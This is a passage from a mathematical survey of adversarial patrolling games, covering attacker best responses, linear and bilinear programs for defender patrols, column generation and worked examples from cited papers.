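H(s, t) = 1 + the sum of σ(s, s′) × H(s′, t) over the states s′ that are not at t,

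which for each target is a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. For the uniform patrol, H = 1 + (2/3)H, so H = 3. If the defender may never come, the expected damage can be infinite.

In Yang and colleagues' model, the attacker also decides how long to stay. It gains a reward in every step of the attack and incurs a penalty M if the defender catches it. The best response is the largest entry in a three-dimensional table indexed by the defender's position, the target and the length of the attack.

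Suppose that each step is worth 1 and the defender uses the uniform patrol on three vertices. The attacker is still free at the start of step k with probability (2/3)^(k−1), and the defender then arrives with probability 1/3. The expected gain from that step is

(2/3)^(k−1) × (1 − M/3).

If M is below 3, every step is worth taking, and the attacker stays until caught, for a total of 3 − M. If M is above 3, the attacker does best not to attack. If most of the value comes in the first few steps, the attacker may prefer to leave after them. Finding the best length in general requires running the recursion up to the longest attack worth considering.

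### Attackers who prefer not to wait

The shortcut from paths to pairs fails if waiting reduces the attacker's payoff, as it does with the discount factor γ of Vorobeychik and colleagues. The attacker then has to choose between attacking now and waiting for a better opportunity, which is an optimal stopping problem.

Let V(s) be the most the attacker can expect when the defender is in state s, and let all attacks have the same duration d. Vorobeychik and colleagues describe V by two kinds of constraint inside a larger program that also looks for the patrol. Once the patrol is fixed, the capture probabilities are known numbers, and what remains is a linear program:

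- minimise the sum of V(s) over all states s
- subject to V(s) ≥ γ^(d−1) × α(t) × (1 − P(t | s)) for every state s and target t,
- and V(s) ≥ γ × the sum of σ(s, s′) × V(s′) over all states s′, for every state s.

The constraints with α(t) ensure that V(s) is at least the attacker's payoff from striking immediately, and the others ensure that it is at least the payoff from waiting one more step. Minimising the sum makes every V(s) equal to the larger of the two. If some V(s) were above both, one could lower it without breaking any constraint, since a smaller V(s) also lowers the value of waiting in the other states. With n states, the program has n unknowns and n constraints for each target, plus n more for waiting.

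As an example, a defender patrols three vertices, always moving to one of the other two with equal probability. Vertex A is worth 2, and B and C are worth 1 each. The attack duration is 2, so every gain carries the same factor γ, which the figures here omit. When the defender has just left A, an attack on A fails with probability 1/2 and has an expected gain of 1. When the defender has just left B, it reaches A within two moves with probability 3/4. The attacker's best expected gain is then 1/2, from attacking either A or B. Similarly, when the defender has just left C, the best expected gain is 1/2, from attacking either A or C.

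A patient attacker waits until the defender leaves A, and gains 1. An impatient attacker who sees the defender leave B can take 1/2 now or wait. Waiting is worth

V = γ × (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × V), and so V = γ/(2 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the value of waiting is 0.818, so the attacker waits. With γ below 2/3, it is less than 1/2, so the attacker strikes at once.

The defender's starting point now matters, because this attacker gains 1 if the patrol starts at A and 0.818 if it starts at B. Brázdil and colleagues proved that for a patient attacker, the value of the game is the same wherever the defender starts.

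The linear program agrees with the table when γ is 1 and the patrol keeps returning to every state. The constraints require V at each state to be at least the average of V over the states that can come next. Where V is smallest, this forces all the next states to have the same value, and likewise the states after them. Since the patrol reaches every state, V is the same everywhere, and the smallest value that satisfies the constraints is the largest entry of the table.

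When the players' interests are not directly opposed, V alone does not determine the defender's payoff, which depends on what the attacker does. Vorobeychik and colleagues therefore add binary variables for whether the attacker waits and which target it chooses.

### Attackers who cannot read the defender's memory

An attacker who sees the defender's path but not its memory may not know which row of the table applies. It can form a belief, a probability for each memory value given everything it has seen, and update this belief after each move by Bayes' rule. The capture probability is then an average over the rows, weighted by the belief. Even with two memory values, the probability of the first can be any number between 0 and 1, so a table with a row for each belief may need infinitely many rows.

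Klaška and colleagues avoid this calculation in *Regstar* by assuming the attacker can read the memory. The resulting score may be lower than the true protection, but the two are equal under the two conditions in their Claim 1.

One condition is that the defender's memory changes by a fixed rule, so that an attacker can work out its value from the defender's path. The defender may choose its next vertex at random, but the current state and that vertex must determine the new memory value.

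The other condition is that the defender can get from any state to any other. The score is the worst case over every edge the defender might use, including edges it uses only once, at the start. The attacker cannot count on seeing an edge that the patrol never returns to.

A small change to the uniform patrol on three vertices shows how far apart the two scores can be. Suppose the defender draws its moves one step ahead, so that when it sets out for a vertex, it has already stored the vertex it will visit after that. The patrol looks the same from outside. An attacker who sees the next move but not the memory still faces a capture probability of 1/3 at the other two vertices. An attacker who can read the memory knows both moves the defender will make during the attack, so it strikes a vertex that neither move reaches, and the protection is 0.

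The *Regstar* score for this patrol is therefore 0, although its protection against an attacker who cannot read the memory is 1/3. A program that relied on the score would discard a patrol as good as the ordinary uniform one. The defender can avoid the problem by using only fixed update rules. Klaška and colleagues prove that such patrols can come arbitrarily close to the best protection any patrol offers.

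### Attackers who have to travel

In most patrolling games, the attacker appears at the target as soon as it decides to strike. *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti, 2017) calls this a worst-case assumption that makes the attacker as strong as possible. In a building or a street network, the attacker has to get to the target first, and the defender may see it on the way.

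*On Dynamic Patrolling Security Games* (Kira, Kamiyama and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker and a defender who move through a network for a fixed number of time steps. The attacker starts at an entrance and must reach one of its targets before time runs out. At each step it receives a penalty that depends on both players' positions. In one version, the penalty is the brightness at the attacker's position divided by the square of the distance between the players, or zero if the defender cannot see the attacker. The attacker minimises the total penalty and the defender maximises it. An encounter does not end the game, so the total measures the attacker's exposure rather than whether the defender catches it.

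Kira and colleagues make a copy of every vertex for each time step. They connect each copy to the next step's copies of the vertices a player could reach by then, including the same vertex, so a route with its timings is a single path through this larger network. The attacker's computation depends on what the attacker knows.

If the attacker knows the defender's exact route in advance, they also know the penalty for being in any place at any time. The best response is the path with the smallest total penalty. Finding it is a shortest path problem, which Dijkstra's algorithm solves efficiently.

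If the defender draws its route at random and the attacker knows only the probabilities, the attacker's best response is still a shortest path. The expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses at each step, so the attacker needs to know only how likely the defender is to be in each place at each time.

If the attacker sees the defender's position at every step and can change course, it no longer has one best path. It needs a plan that says where to go next for every combination of the two positions and the time. This is a Markov decision process, a problem in which someone makes a series of choices and chance influences what follows each one. Let V_θ(u, v) be the smallest expected cost still to come at time θ when the defender is at u and the attacker at v. Let r(u, v) be the cost of that moment, and p_θ(u, u′) the probability that the defender moves from u to u′. Then

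V_θ(u, v) = r(u, v) + the minimum over the attacker's moves v′ of the sum over u′ of p_θ(u, u′) × V_{θ+1}(u′, v′).

The calculation works backwards from the last time step, where there are no later moves to consider. It is larger when the attacker watches the patrol, because it must cover every combination of the two players' positions and the time. A building with 50 rooms and 100 time steps has 252,500 of these combinations, counting the starting time, but only 5,050 combinations of room and time.

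For example, suppose the defender picks one of two corridors at random and stays there for two steps. The attacker spends the first step in the lobby, must go through one of the corridors in the second, and loses 1 if it meets the defender. If it knows only the probabilities, its expected loss is 1/2. If it can see from the lobby which corridor the defender is in, it takes the other one and loses nothing, just as it would if it had known the route in advance.

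Kira and colleagues suggest that the same method can minimise the attacker's chance of being detected, with log(1 − p) as the cost, where p is the probability of detection given the attacker's and defender's positions. Their formula omits a minus sign, without which the attacker would seek out the defender. With the sign corrected, the method works for a defender whose route is known, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. It doesn't work in general for a random defender, because the average of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the average. Suppose p is 0 half the time and 0.75 the other half at one spot, and always 0.4 at a second. The attacker gets past the first spot with probability 0.625 and the second with probability 0.6, but the average of the logarithms favours the second.

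The problem of finding the defender's best patrol also changes with what the attacker knows:

| What the attacker knows | Attacker's best response | Program for the defender's best patrol |
|---|---|---|
| The exact route | Shortest path | Mixed-integer linear program |
| The probabilities only | Shortest path | Linear program |
| The probabilities and the defender's position at each step | Markov decision process | Bilinear program |

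In a mixed-integer linear program, some unknowns must be whole numbers, which usually makes the program much harder to solve. Here those unknowns are 0 or 1, since the defender either takes a connection or doesn't. In the bilinear program, the unknown probabilities of the defender's moves are multiplied by the unknown values V. All three programs grow only polynomially with the size of the network.

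### Attackers who strike more than once

Klaška and colleagues remark in *Regstar* that the defender's best patrol stays the same if the attacker can strike again after completing an attack. A patient attacker waits for the best pair to recur, so the defender still wants to minimise the largest entry in the table. They make exceptions for cases where the defender needs time to deal with an attack it discovers, or where several attackers strike at once.

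The best response can still be easy to compute when the attacker has several strikes. Suppose the attacker has k strikes and can strike each target only once, and the defender keeps to its patrol whatever happens. The attacker can then wait for the best moment at each target separately, so it finds the largest entry in each column of the table and adds up the k largest of these. Against the uniform patrol, with A worth 2 and B and C worth 1 each, an attacker with two strikes gains 0.889 + 0.444 = 1.333. But the patrol that minimises this sum does not always minimise the largest entry.

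The calculation becomes much harder when the defender reacts. *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (De Nittis and Gatti, 2018) studies a defender who has an alarm at every target and knows at once which one is under attack. If the attacker has only one strike, the defender should wait at a well-chosen vertex and take the shortest path to the alarm. With two strikes, the attacker can use one to draw the defender away from the other target.

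In one of their examples, two targets lie at the ends of a line, four edges apart, and an attack takes four steps. If both attacks must start together, a defender standing at one end saves both targets, because it has just enough time to walk to the other end. If the attacks can start at different times, the attacker strikes the far target first, then the near one as soon as the defender has taken a step towards the far one. The defender can then save only one target, and De Nittis and Gatti show that no other starting point is better.

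The defender may do badly by taking the shortest path. In another example, an attack takes five steps, and the defender can reach the first target attacked in either three steps or four. If the defender takes the shorter path, the attacker can wait one step and then strike a second target, and the defender can no longer save both. The longer path lets the defender save both.

Deciding whether the defender can reach every attacked target in time is NP-hard, even when all the attacks start together and the graph has no cycles. For k attacked targets and a given starting vertex, De Nittis and Gatti use an algorithm whose running time grows like 2^k × k⁵. This expression is about 2,000 for three targets and 100 million for ten. The attacker also has more combinations to choose from, with 190 pairs among 20 targets and 15,504 groups of five. For any fixed number of attacks, De Nittis and Gatti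 can compute the optimal play of both sides in polynomial time, even when the attacks start at different times.

De Nittis and Gatti's method assumes that the defender knows how many strikes the attacker has. If the defender guesses one too many or one too few, the ratio between its result and the result of a correct guess can be arbitrarily bad. De Nittis and Gatti consider the difference between the two results a fairer measure, and this difference grows with the size of the error.

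## Linear programs for a patrol the attacker cannot see

If the attacker knows the defender's probabilities but sees nothing of the patrol, a linear program gives the best patrol. Such an attacker learns nothing by waiting, so it may as well choose its target and start time in advance. The defender can likewise pick a whole route at random before setting out. Each player then picks one item from a finite list, as in the game with a stationary guard, but the length of the defender's list makes the problem difficult.

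### One unknown for each route

Suppose that the game lasts T steps, that an attack on target t takes up d(t) consecutive steps, and that it fails if the defender is at t in any of them. Let x(w) be the probability that the defender walks route w. When all targets have equal worth, the defender's program is to

- maximise v
- subject to, for every target t and start time τ, the sum of x(w) over the routes that stop this attack being at least v,
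- with probabilities x(w) that are not negative and add up to 1.

If some targets are worth more than others, the defender instead minimises z, subject to z ≥ α(t) × (1 − the same sum) for every attack.

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with one unknown for each constraint of the original and one constraint for each unknown. Here the dual is the attacker's own problem. Let y(t, τ) be the probability that the attacker strikes t at step τ. The attacker's program is to

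- minimise u
- subject to, for every route w, the sum of y(t, τ) over the attacks that w stops being at most u,
- with probabilities y(t, τ) that are not negative and add up to 1.

Any choice of x guarantees the defender at least v, and any choice of y holds the defender to at most u, so v can never exceed u. The largest v equals the smallest u by the duality theorem of linear programming. We can therefore prove that a patrol is optimal by finding an attacker's strategy whose u equals the patrol's v.

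### Three vertices in a line

In a small example, three targets A, B and C lie in a line. At each step, the defender can stay put or move to a neighbouring target. An attack lasts two steps. If the game also lasts two steps, the attack has one possible start time and the defender has seven possible routes. The order of the two visits doesn't matter, so the routes give only five different columns of the matrix, in which a 1 means that the route stops the attack.

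| | Stay at A | A and B | Stay at B | B and C | Stay at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack on B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attack on C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The defender gives probability 1/2 to "A and B" and 1/2 to "B and C". The capture probability is then 1/2 at A, 1 at B and 1/2 at C, so v = 1/2. The attacker strikes A or C with probability 1/2 each. No column has a 1 in both rows A and C, so no route stops more than half of these attacks, and u = 1/2. Since u = v, both strategies are optimal and the value is 1/2.

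The result is the same for a longer game. The defender picks one of the two pairs at random and alternates between its vertices, so it visits both in any two successive steps. The attacker picks any start time and strikes one of the ends at random. Adding an edge between A and C would make the value 2/3.

This kind of proof works even when the lists are infinite. Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki (2020), in *Continuous Patrolling Games*, let the attacker strike any point of a network of roads or pipelines. In the simplest case, a closed tour of length μ covers every stretch exactly once. The defender covers one unit of length per unit of time, and an attack takes time a, where a is less than μ. A defender who starts the tour at a random point catches an attack at any point with probability a/μ. An attacker who fixes a time and picks a point at random is caught with probability at most a/μ by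 any patrol, by the same argument that gives the bound m/n on a graph.

The attacker may have to randomise its start time as well as its target. For the line of six vertices with an attack duration of 3 and a game of five steps, the program has 340 routes and 18 attacks. Alpern and colleagues show that the attacker attains the value 3/8 (0.375) with eight equally likely attacks: one on each end at each of the three possible start times, and one on each of the two middle vertices at the second start time. If the attacker had to treat all start times alike, the defender could achieve 13/30 (0.433).

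### Too many routes

The line of three vertices has 7 routes of two steps, 8,119 of ten steps and 54,608,393 of twenty. The number of attacks grows much more slowly. A game of twenty steps has 19 start times for each of the three targets, or 57 attacks. The defender's program therefore has more than 54 million unknowns and 57 constraints, plus one that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Almost all of those unknowns can be zero, because a linear program that has an optimal solution has one with no more non-zero unknowns than constraints. Some optimal patrol therefore mixes at most 57 routes. Finding these routes is difficult. One can either describe the patrol without listing routes, or start with a few routes and add others as they prove useful.

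### Flows instead of routes

To avoid listing routes, make a copy of every vertex for every step, as Kira and colleagues do for the attacker's best response. The unknown f(u, v, τ) is the probability that the defender is at u at step τ and at v at step τ + 1. These unknowns form a flow through the copies. They must satisfy two conditions:

- the flows out of the first step add up to 1,
- at every later copy of a vertex, except those of the last step, the flow in equals the flow out.

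The line of three vertices has seven edges, counting both directions and the option to stay, so a game of twenty steps has 7 × 19 = 133 unknowns.

Every mixture of routes produces such a flow. Conversely, a defender can turn any flow into a patrol by moving from u to v at step τ with probability f(u, v, τ) divided by the total flow out of u at that step. Different mixtures can produce the same flow, but this does not matter as long as the capture probabilities depend only on the flow.

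The defender's random routes can be represented as flows on a time-expanded network, which has a copy of each location for every step. If a single step decides the outcome, the constraint for each attack is linear, because the chance that the defender is at target t at step τ is the sum of the flows into that copy of t. Fang, Jiang and Tambe used this in 2013 to protect moving targets. Kira and colleagues describe a method that also uses these flows, in which the attacker chooses a target and a time.

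*A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Spatio-Temporal Security Games* (2017) has a similar setting, with targets such as ferries moving along a line. A target's value may change over time, for instance as a ferry's passenger numbers change. A patrol boat protects every target within a certain distance, so the capture probability for a single boat is the sum of its flows into all positions within that distance of the target. With several boats, this sum can be too high. If two boats are each near a ferry half the time, the flows add up to 1, but the ferry is protected only half the time if both boats come and go together. The paper shows that one can still compute the best strategy for several patrols on a line in polynomial time.

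The US Coast Guard and the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department have both used game-theoretic schedules. Kira and colleagues link the Coast Guard to the work on moving targets, and the Sheriff's Department to a system for random fare inspections on public transport.

In Kira and colleagues' model, the attacker's best response is the path with the smallest expected penalty, so the defender maximises the length of a shortest path. To write this as a single linear program, they give each copy of a vertex a variable ρ, which stands for the expected penalty built up on the way there. Along any connection, ρ may rise by no more than that connection's expected penalty, which is a sum of flows, each multiplied by a fixed number. For given flows, the largest possible difference in ρ between the attacker's entrance and exit is the length of the shortest path. The defender maximises this difference over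 the flows and ρ together.

Kira and colleagues solved this program for square grids from 3 × 3 to 10 × 10 cells over 100 time steps. If a player can stay or move to any of four neighbouring cells, the largest case has about 100,000 unknowns. The constraints are dense because the penalty in one cell depends on the chance that the defender is in any of the others. They concede that the computing time is considerable. Scoring a given patrol is much easier, and they did this for grids of up to 100 × 100 cells over 200 steps. The exact optimum is still useful on small maps as a standard of comparison. They used it to show that a robot that moves at random falls further behind the best patrol as obstacles fill the grid.

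### Attacks that last several steps

The flow program still works when the attack duration is 2. The chance of at least one visit to t in steps τ and τ + 1 is the chance of being there at τ, plus the chance of being there at τ + 1, minus the chance of being there both times. This last probability is the flow from t to itself between the two steps, so the expression is linear in the flows.

Alpern and colleagues make the program smaller still for patrols that repeat after an even number of steps. Any two successive steps of a patrol touch at most one edge, so the defender only needs to choose edges and go back and forth along them. They give each edge a weight and minimise the total weight, requiring the weights of the edges at each vertex to add up to at least 1. The value of the game is 1 divided by this total. One of their example graphs has a triangle b, c, d and a connected pair a, e,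 with some links between the two parts. The best weights are 1 for the pair and 1/2 for each side of the triangle. These add up to 5/2, so the value is 2/5. The defender goes back and forth between a and e with probability 2/5, and along each side of the triangle with probability 1/5.

With an attack duration of 3, the flow no longer determines the capture probability. On the line of three vertices, suppose the defender starts at A or C with probability 1/2 each, goes to B, and then either turns back or goes on to the other end. Both plans have a flow of 1/2 in each direction between B and each end. But if an attack on A lasts all three steps, a defender who turns back stops it with probability 1/2, while one who goes on always stops it. The flows into A add up to 1 in both cases, because the sum counts twice a defender who starts at A and returns there.

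The program becomes linear again if the state includes the defender's recent moves. For an attack duration of 3, it can have one unknown for the probability of each stretch of three successive vertices at each possible starting step. The capture probability is the sum of these unknowns over the stretches that start with the attack and contain the target. Successive stretches must agree on the two vertices they share, which again requires flow in to equal flow out. The line of three vertices has 17 such stretches and a game of twenty steps has 18 starting steps, so the program has 306 unknowns.

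In general, the defender has to remember its last d − 1 vertices, where d is the longest attack duration. The number of unknowns grows linearly with the length of the game but exponentially with the attack duration. If the graph has ten fully connected vertices and the defender may stay put, an attack duration of 10 gives 10 billion stretches for each starting step.

### Adding routes only when they help

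The alternative is to keep the program with one unknown per route but to start with only a few routes. This is column generation, so called because each route is a column of the table. It repeats three steps:

1. Solve the defender's program with the routes found so far. The result is a mixture with some guarantee v, and the dual gives the attacker's best mixture y against those routes.
2. Among all possible routes, find one that stops the largest share of the attacks in y. Call that share u.
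3. If u equals v, stop. Otherwise add the route and start again.

The value of the full game lies between v and u, because the defender can guarantee v with the routes it has, and the attacker can limit the defender's payoff from any route to at most u by playing y. If the calculation takes too long, one can stop early, and the defender's guarantee will be at most u − v below the value of the full game.

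In the two-step game on the line of three vertices, suppose the calculation starts with only the route from A to B. An attack on C always succeeds, so v = 0 and the attacker strikes C. The route from B to C stops that attack, so u = 1, and the defender adds it. With both routes, v = 1/2 and the attacker strikes A and C with equal probability. No route stops more than half of these attacks, so u = 1/2 as well, and the calculation ends after examining two routes in full. In a longer game, the calculation may take more rounds, because the attacker can mix attacks on A and C at different times, and one route can then stop both.

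When the list of attacks is also long, one can start with a few attacks as well and add the attacker's best response in each round, which makes the method a double oracle. The attacker's best response is easy to compute. For each target and start time, one adds up the probabilities of the routes in the mixture that stop the attack, then chooses the attack with the smallest total, or the one with the largest expected gain if the targets differ in worth.

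Finding the defender's best route is much harder. If every attack lasts one step, y(t, τ) is the reward for being at t at step τ, and the best route is the path through the copies with the largest total reward. Working backwards through the steps finds this path and uses every edge once per step. If attacks last longer, a second visit during the same attack adds no reward, so the reward for a visit depends on where the defender has been. The backward calculation then needs a separate entry for each sequence of the last d − 1 vertices.

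This takes polynomial time for any fixed attack duration, but the problem is NP-hard if the duration can grow with the graph. Suppose a graph has n vertices, and the attacker picks one uniformly at random and attacks it from the first step for n steps. A route stops every possible attack only if it visits all n vertices in n steps, and so visits each exactly once. Deciding whether a graph contains such a route, called a Hamiltonian path, is NP-complete.

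Any route that stops more than a share v of the attacks in y is worth trying, so a fast heuristic can supply routes for most of the calculation. An exact search is necessary only at the end, to prove that there is no better route.

Column generation also suits games in which the hiding player has many routes. In *The Price of Covertness* (2026), a vehicle must reach its destination in an uncertain current while a defender decides how to divide its sensing effort. The vehicle has infinitely many routes, so the program starts with a few and finds each new one by solving a differential equation for the best route against the latest mixture of sensor allocations. The gap between the upper and lower bounds again limits the error.

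### Attacks of random length

In the programs so far, both players know exactly how long an attack takes. Lin, Atkinson and colleagues (2013), in *A Graph Patrol Problem with Random Attack Times*, make the duration random at each vertex, with a distribution both players know and a maximum of B steps. The patrol goes on indefinitely, and the attacker chooses only where to strike, because it cannot time its attack to the patrol's movements.

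For this attacker, all that matters about the defender's past is the number of steps since its last visit to each vertex, up to B + 1. A list of these numbers is a state. Let x(s, j) be the share of all steps in which the patrol is in state s and the defender goes to j next. The defender's program is to

- minimise δ
- subject to the average cost of an attack on each vertex being at most δ,
- with the share of steps that enter each state equal to the share that leave it,
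- and with shares that are not negative and add up to 1.

The cost of an attack is linear because each state contributes a fixed number times its share of the steps. For vertex i, this number is the damage c(i) multiplied by the expected number of attacks that finish there in the next step, if attacks begin at an average rate of one per step. The program that Lin and colleagues print omits the condition that the shares add up to 1. Without it, setting every share to zero would make the cost zero.

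This flow program has to keep track of a very long history, so its size is a problem even on small graphs. It has over 8 million states with eight vertices and a limit of ten steps, and over 25 billion with ten vertices and a limit of 15. Lin and colleagues computed exact solutions for fully connected graphs of up to 7 vertices and for lines of up to 14 vertices, where the defender has fewer choices.

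For larger graphs, Lin and colleagues build a small set of repeating routes and solve the route-based program for those alone. The routes come from a simulated contest. In each round, a heuristic looks a few steps ahead and builds a route against the targets the attacker has chosen so far. The attacker then adds the target where an attack would do the most damage against all the routes built so far. After ten rounds per vertex, Lin and colleagues add the routes that stay at a single vertex and some routes that concentrate on one vertex while covering others. The final linear program has only one constraint per vertex, and one unknown per route plus one for the value.

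They tested the method on 1,000 random examples of each type and size. The table gives the results for the largest graphs with a known optimum. The excess is the percentage by which the attacker's chance of success exceeds its smallest possible value.

| Graph | Vertices | Average excess | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7 | 0.32% | 0.60 seconds |
| Line | 14 | 0.35% | 8.97 seconds |
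| Circle | 9 | 0.45% | 1.48 seconds |
| Random tree | 9 | 0.82% | 1.41 seconds |
| Hexagonal grid | 8 | 0.74% | 1.90 seconds |

A defender who walks up and down a line of six vertices gives the attacker a chance of success about 21% above the minimum.

Because a heuristic constructs the routes, the method has no built-in proof that it has come close to the optimum. Lin and colleagues obtain one from another linear program, whose unknowns are the rate at which the defender uses each edge and the rate at which it returns to each vertex after a gap of k steps. If an attack lasts exactly d steps and starts at a random time, it fails if it starts within the last d steps of a gap. Its capture probability is therefore the sum over k of

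(rate of gaps of length k) × (the smaller of k and d).

Every real patrol satisfies the constraints of this program, but some solutions do not correspond to any patrol. No patrol can therefore do better for the defender than the program's optimal value. This bound was on average less than 0.5% below the true optimum in the cases where Lin and colleagues could compute both. For graphs of 18 vertices, where they could not compute the optimum, the heuristic's average result was within 3% of the bound.

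They consider about 20 vertices the limit for a single defender, who would have little chance of catching anyone on a larger graph. They note that the Boston port patrol divides the port into nine areas. In a later article, *Optimal Patrol to Uncover Threats in Time When Detection Is Imperfect*, Lin, Atkinson and Glazebrook (2014) also allow for the defender overlooking an attack.

### Sites with travel between them

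Good strategies for some hidden patrols need no linear program over routes. *Quasi-regular sequences and optimal schedules for security games* (Kempe, Schulman and Tamuz, 2017) studies targets that are all one unit of time apart. The attacker chooses a target i, which has worth α(i), a start time and a length t. The attacker gains t × α(i) if it leaves before the defender comes and nothing otherwise. The worths add up to 1, and no target is worth more than 1/2.

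Suppose that the defender visits target i at perfectly regular intervals of 1/α(i), starting at a random time. An attack of length t, if it is shorter than the interval, escapes with probability 1 − tα(i), so its expected gain is

tα(i) × (1 − tα(i)).

The gain is largest when the attack lasts half an interval, and is then 1/4 at every target. The defender usually cannot visit every target at perfectly regular intervals. With worths of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, for example, the defender would have to visit one target every two steps and another every three, and the two visits would soon fall on the same step.

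Kempe and colleagues prove that the defender can do as well as with perfectly regular visits if the longest gap between visits to a target is at most twice the shortest. An attack lasting half the average gap is then never longer than the shortest gap, so it can meet at most one visit. Its capture probability therefore equals the expected number of visits during the attack, as with perfect regularity, and the attacker gains no more from attacks of other lengths. Random schedules with this property always exist, and an efficient algorithm finds them.

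They also give a simpler schedule that keeps the attacker's best gain within 0.6% of the minimum. The defender divides a circle into arcs proportional to the targets' worths, picks a random starting point, and moves the point about 0.618 of the way round at each step, visiting the target whose arc it lands in. Drawing each target independently is much worse. With many targets of small worth, the time to the next visit is then nearly exponentially distributed, and the attacker's best gain rises from 1/4 to 1/e, or about 0.368.

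*Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues, 2026) studies sites with different travel times between them, where finding an attacker also takes time. While the defender searches site i, it detects an attacker there at a rate λ(i), so a search of length x misses the attacker with probability e^(−λ(i)x). The attacker does damage until the defender finds it, and may know the schedule but not the defender's current position. The defender tries to minimise the longest expected time to detection at any site.

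If travel took no time, the defender would divide its effort among the sites in proportion to 1/λ(i). With three sites and a rate of 1 at each, the expected time to detection would be 3. With a travel time of 1 between each pair, the defender searches each site for 2.23 units of time in the best cycle that visits each site once, and the expected time to detection is 5.33.

To find such a cycle when the rates differ, Mellor and colleagues first fix the total search time. They then move search time from the best-protected site to the worst-protected until the expected detection times are equal. Finally, they vary the total, assuming that the result steadily improves and then steadily worsens as the total grows. Their computations support this assumption, but they do not prove it.

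The best order of visits depends on the layout. On a line, searching on both the outward and return journeys provably beats searching only on the way out. For three sites one unit apart, it cuts the expected time from 5.93 to 5.66. When four sites form a ring of two distant pairs, visiting each site once per round gives an expected time of 21.37, but visiting both sites of a pair twice before crossing to the other pair gives 16.53. The examples have only three or four sites, and the method does not show how much another pattern might improve on the best one found. The time without travel is a lower bound, but in the example with three sites it is 3 against 5.33, too far below to settle the question.

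### When the players value targets differently

If the players value the targets differently, the defender solves one program for each possible attack, as Basilico and colleagues do for a patrol that the attacker can see. For a hidden patrol, each of these programs is linear. Conitzer and Sandholm proposed the method in 2006. The program for a given attack

- maximises the defender's expected payoff if this attack takes place,
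- subject to the attacker gaining at least as much from it as from any other attack.

Some of these programs may have no solution, because no patrol would make the corresponding attack the attacker's best choice. The defender adopts the best solution from the remaining programs.

Take the two-step game on the line of three vertices again. Suppose that the attacker gains 2 from A and 1 from each of B and C, while the defender loses 1 at A or B but 4 at C. The three programs give these results:

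| Attack the program assumes | Capture probability at A, B, C | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3, 1, 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3, 1, 1/3 | 8/3 |

The defender chooses the patrol in the first row. The attacker would gain 2/3 from either A or C, and the method assumes that the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour. The defender can ensure this by guarding A very slightly less, so that A becomes the better target for the attacker.

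A defender who expected the attack that hurts it most would guard A with probability 1/5 and C with probability 4/5, to make its losses at A and C equal. The attacker would then strike A, and the defender would lose 4/5 instead of 1/3.

There is one program for each attack, which makes 57 for the twenty-step game on this line. Each program can use flows instead of routes whenever the flow determines the capture probabilities. For a visible patrol, the method in *A Formal Framework for Mobile Robot Patrolling in Arbitrary Environments with Adversaries* (2009) first looks for a patrol that makes every attack unprofitable, and solves the separate programs only if none exists. The objective in each program is still linear, but the constraints contain products of two unknowns.

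## Why a visible patrol is not a linear program

The linear programs for hidden patrols work because the attacker's chance of success is an average over everything the defender might be doing. An attacker who sees the defender can wait until the defender is in the worst position, so the patrol has to give good protection from every vertex it passes through. For a memoryless defender, the capture probability P(t | v) from vertex v is a polynomial in the move probabilities σ whose degree is the attack duration.

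### Where the products come from

If attacks last one step, P(t | v) is simply σ(v, t), the probability that the next move goes to t. With a patient attacker, the defender then has to

- minimise z
- subject to z ≥ α(t) × (1 − σ(v, t)) for every vertex v and target t,
- with the probabilities at each vertex adding up to 1.

This is a linear program. If attacks last two steps, the defender can also reach t by way of another vertex x, and

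P(t | v) = σ(v, t) + the sum of σ(v, x) × σ(x, t) over the vertices x other than t.

Both factors in each product are unknown. An attack of ten steps gives products of ten unknowns.

The example with three equal targets and an attack duration of 2 shows the effect. Suppose the defender stays where it is with probability s and goes to each of the other two vertices with probability (1 − s)/2. If the attacker strikes the vertex the defender has just left, the capture probability is

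s + (1 − s) × (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s²)/2.

If it strikes one of the other two, the capture probability is

(1 − s)(3 + s)/4.

The first expression rises with s and the second falls. They meet at s = 1/3, where both are 5/9, so the uniform patrol is the best of this family. A defender who never stays put gets 1/2, because the attacker strikes the vertex the defender has just left.

A curve isn't an obstacle when there is one unknown, but with many unknowns the lack of convexity is. In a linear program, the average of two solutions is always a solution at least as good as the worse of the two, so a method that keeps improving its current solution ends at the best one. The average of two patrols can be worse than both, so the same method may not find the best patrol.

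Take the same three vertices with an attack duration of 3. A defender who always goes clockwise stops every attack, and so does one who always goes anticlockwise. The average of the two patrols goes each way with probability 1/2, and if the attacker strikes the vertex the defender has just left, it succeeds one time in four. More generally, a defender who goes clockwise with probability q has a protection of

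1 − q(1 − q),

which is worst exactly halfway between the two perfect patrols. A method that improves q step by step ends at one cycle or the other, depending on where it starts. Here both ends are equally good, but on other graphs such a method can stop at a patrol that is better than its neighbours and still far from the best.

Hidden patrols avoid these products by using flows over stretches of several vertices, and it is worth seeing why that doesn't help here. Let f(i, j, k) be the share of the time that the defender is at i, then j, then k, and let w(i) be the share of the time it is at i. For an attack duration of 2, an attacker who sees the current vertex and remembers nothing else faces a capture probability of at least z if, for every vertex i and target t,

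the sum of f(i, j, k) over the stretches with j = t or k = t ≥ z × w(i).

For any fixed z this is linear, and one can find the largest possible z by trying values. On the three vertices, the largest z is 2/3. The defender never stays put, returns to the vertex it came from with probability 2/3, and otherwise goes to the third vertex.

An attacker who remembers one more vertex does better. If the defender is at A and came from C, an attack on B fails with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, so the protection is no higher than that of the uniform patrol. Longer stretches would cover this attacker, but the defender's moves would then depend on still older vertices, and an attacker with a longer memory could exploit those. To end the chase, the defender's moves must depend only on what the attacker already sees. For a memoryless defender, this means that

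f(i, j, k) × w(j) = f(i, j) × f(j, k),

where f(i, j) is the share of the time it is at i and then j. The products are back.

### The bilinear program

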